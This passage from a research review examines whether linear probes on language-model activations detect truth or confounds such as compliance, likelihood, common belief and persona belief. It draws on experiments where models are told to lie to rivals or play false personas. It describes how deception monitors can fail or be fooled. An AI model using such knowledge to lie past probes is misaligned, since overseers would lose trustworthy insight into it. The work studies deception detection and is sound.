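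Other experiments in the paper are also consistent with a mixture of signals. After removing directions that worked across many kinds of data, Ying and colleagues still found directions that worked on one kind and were near chance on the others. In their model of the transfer results, most of the shared capacity went to groups of three to six kinds of data, rather than to all kinds or just one. When they changed Llama-3.1-8B's activations along the specific directions, its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones increased slightly on average, while changes along the general direction reduced it. The paper suggests that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones.

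It would be better to train the probe with each kind of data left out in turn. A probe that relies on a general signal should still work on the omitted kind, while one that combines separate shortcuts should fail there.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Even within a single task, the training labels may not determine what a probe detects. In the secret-value game of *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the model should tell allies the truth and lie to rivals, so the true value and the prescribed answer are the same in every conversation with an ally. A probe trained on those conversations to predict the true value therefore has the same weights and scores as one trained to predict the prescribed answer.

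In conversations with rivals, the true value and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. The ally-trained probe's AUROC of 0.006 for the true value therefore means 0.994 for the prescribed answer. More conversations with allies can't settle which of the two the probe detects, just as more affirmative statements can't separate truth from whether two names belong together.

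The probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 with rivals. It isn't the original probe with its sign reversed, because a reversed probe would get the conversations with allies wrong. But training it required labelled conversations in which the model should lie, and someone monitoring a model that hasn't yet been caught lying may have none.

The same ambiguous labels can produce a probe that follows the prescribed answer or one that follows the true value. Two other models in the study learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the secret value, and their ally-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true value.

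Retraining a probe for each prompt can also make comparisons between prompts misleading. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B received differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Probes retrained on the ally conversations for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals. A fixed probe, trained only once, scored from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same conversations. For one wording, the retrained and fixed probes both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on conversations with rivals. A difference in AUROC between retrained probes is therefore not enough to show that the model's representation has changed.

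The study also used prompts in which the model had to infer the value by comparing the lengths of two queues, to test whether mixed training recovers more than a copy of a value stated in the prompt. On an instructed version of Gemma-2-9B, a mixed-trained probe was at chance on these prompts up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, whereas a stated value was readable by layer 4. This delay is good evidence against copying in that version of the task. However, in a reward-trained version of the model, a probe trained on stated values and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on inferred ones. Mixed training therefore separated truth from the prescribed answer but didn't produce a general truth probe.

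### When a rival feature transfers too

When a probe succeeds on held-out data, that rules out only features that don't agree with truth in that data. If another feature agrees with truth in every dataset, a probe that detects it will pass every test. Common belief is the hardest feature to separate from truth, since the two agree on simple facts whether they are affirmed or negated. Plausibility and coherence with the surrounding text often agree with truth too, but are easier to separate from it.

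Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how much the surrounding text affects a probe's output. They used science questions with a proposed answer, preceded by premises that bear on it. On Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained without premises was 93% accurate. But random characters in place of the premises moved its output, on average, about as far as the real premises did, and unrelated premises moved it 0.90 times as far. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.52 and 0.58. So even an accurate probe can respond strongly to irrelevant text.

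Role-play can separate present-day truth from what a character would believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five general types from the past. For each character, the researchers wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's view that an ether carries light, and 120 false statements that the character would have rejected, on matching topics. They scored both sets with probes trained on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements.

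Role-play lowered the scores of statements the character believes less than those of statements the character rejects. This was true for all 15 characters, both when the model received a character prompt and when the researchers fine-tuned it on answers in character. Since both sets of statements are false, truth can't explain the difference. The probe may respond to what the character believes, or to how well a statement fits the conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood.

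They also put the scores on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, and measured how much training raised the false statements. As a separate check on the model's commitment, they had it assert a false claim and then asked whether it was sure, since many experts disagreed:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
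| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes the model broadly harmful | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row covers false claims such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The 0.12 is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives it as a gap between two kinds of statement.

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's output much more than what it represents as true. The small rise and the low rate of defended claims support this. But after the first kind of training, the believed falsehoods averaged 0.43, so they must have started near 0.38 if both figures use the same scale. The rejected falsehoods had similar scores. The probe may therefore score historical falsehoods as less false than statements that put a city in the wrong country, even before any role-play.

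The probe scores also correlated with whether the model defended a claim, but only weakly (0.21). The paper reports a cosine of −0.003 between the truth direction and one that separates believed from rejected falsehoods, as evidence that the probe doesn't simply detect what a character would endorse. This is weak evidence, because two directions with a cosine near zero can still give correlated scores. The correlation between the two directions' scores would be more informative.

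### Eight probes tested on false personas

von Klinski and colleagues used 15 personas in their role-play test, with 1,486 questions on which the persona is wrong. Three language models answered each question as an ordinary assistant and again as the persona, for a total of 8,916 answers.

In the first version of the test, each answer comes after its original prompt. In the second, both come after the persona's prompt. Three further tests set truth against another feature:

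- **Likelihood:** earlier rounds of a game reward false answers, which makes the false answer more probable.
- **Persona belief:** the prompt gives a character a false private belief but doesn't ask the model to express it.
- **Compliance:** the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it.

The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for eight earlier probes, an adapted version of one of them, and a new probe:

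| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and translations, plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, adapted to chats | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
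| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

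Six of the nine earlier versions scored between 0.86 and 0.94 with separate prompts, which would normally count as good transfer. With the shared prompt, two of the six fell below chance, two lost about 0.10 or 0.12, and two barely changed.

von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures partly to likelihood and compliance. When the prompts are separate, each answer complies with its own prompt, so compliance doesn't predict truth, but likelihood does. In 83% of the pairs, the assistant's true answer was more probable than the persona's false one. With the shared prompt, the false answer is usually the more probable one, and it is also the one that complies.

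But the individual scores don't follow this pattern closely. The probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, but reached an AUROC of 0.901 with the shared persona prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a higher compliance score but reached only 0.328. On Gemma 4 31B, that probe passed all three feature tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of only 0.171 with the shared prompt. The paper concludes that other confounding features probably remain.

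The new probe is trained on affirmative and negated facts, along with questions that the model has been told to answer incorrectly. On those questions, the false answer follows the instruction and has more than 99% of the probability, so a probe that relies on compliance or likelihood misclassifies them during training. As the paper says, the new probe's perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on personas is more impressive, since the training data contained no personas.

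Even this score doesn't separate truth from common belief. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant consistently answered correctly, because they wanted to test for knowledge that the model has but contradicts when playing a character. In their data, the true answer is therefore always the assistant's usual answer, and on questions like whether the Earth is round, it is also what most people believe.

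Separating what the model represents as true from what most people believe requires statements that the model represents as true but most people reject, and popular claims that it represents as false. TruthfulQA's misconceptions come close, but a probe trained on them could learn the wording instead. A fairer test would train the probe on other data, then test it on misconceptions and corrections written in the same style.
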